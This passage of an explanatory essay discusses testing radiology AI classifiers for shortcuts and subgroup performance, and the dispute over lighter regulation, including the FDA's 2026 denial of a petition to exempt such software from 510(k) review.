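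The amount of work depends mostly on how rare the finding is. If 80% of a hospital's pneumothorax images show a chest drain, the hospital needs to review about 500 of them to find 100 without one. Two readers spending a minute each on every image would take about 17 hours between them. Searching radiology reports could reduce this, although reports don't always mention drains. Without a search, collecting 100 examples of a finding present in 2% of all scans would take about ten times as long. That may be too much for one hospital but not for a manufacturer or a group of hospitals.

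Testing what a classifier's diagnosis depends on is mainly a job for manufacturers. Concept activation vectors require access to the network's internal values, which commercial products rarely provide. Making counterfactual images requires a generator and control classifiers to check it. A hospital can still run simpler tests without access to the network's internals, such as comparing matched patients or covering a marker in the corner of an X-ray and running the image again.

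Before requiring tests of clinical concepts, a regulator would have to decide which ones to trust. Some methods give conflicting results for the same classifier, and an image generator meant to change one concept can change several at once. Requiring results for known subgroups, such as patients with untreated pneumothorax, is easier to justify because it needs only correct labels and enough patients.

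### The dispute over lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that delay also harms patients. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company Harrison.ai argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. It blames regulation for this limited use. In October 2025, the FDA received a petition to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, including software that detects or diagnoses disease or puts urgent scans first. The FDA gave official notice of the request in *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification*.

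According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), a manufacturer with one cleared product of this kind could have launched a similar one without review, within certain limits, but would have had to monitor it after launch. Skipping review would have saved substantial time, since the median time from submission to clearance for AI devices in 2025 was 142 days, according to IntuitionLabs.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover new products as well as small changes to existing ones. It added that prospective trials are still scarce and that developers train most imaging models on retrospective data. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after launch (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*).

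The FDA has the better argument on new classifiers. A company's earlier clearance is some evidence that it tests its products properly, but a new network can learn a new shortcut from new data. Monitoring would be a weak replacement for review if a hospital needs months to notice a drop in sensitivity. Pooling results from many hospitals would shorten that time, but only if the hospitals collected diagnoses the same way.

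It is also doubtful that regulation explains the low use of AI. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. But IntuitionLabs notes that, as of mid-2024, the US government's health insurance agency had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices. A hospital may leave a cleared product unused because nobody pays for it, or because faster reports don't lead to faster treatment.

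MedTech Europe, an industry association, argues in its *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* that Europe's device regulations are already rigorous and that the AI Act duplicates them, adding paperwork without raising standards. It says manufacturers will still face parallel requirements under both laws after the Omnibus deal. The objection is fair where the two laws demand the same document in different formats, but it is weaker for subgroup results in the instructions for use, because doctors and hospitals often can't get those results today.

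Newer products will make these choices harder. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as models that write text about a scan. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging these devices by how independently they operate and how serious a wrong output would be, but warns that badly designed rules could delay access to useful tools. One sensitivity and one specificity can't validate a model that can answer thousands of questions about an image. Its manufacturer will have to decide which findings to test separately, and regulators will have to decide whether those tests are enough.
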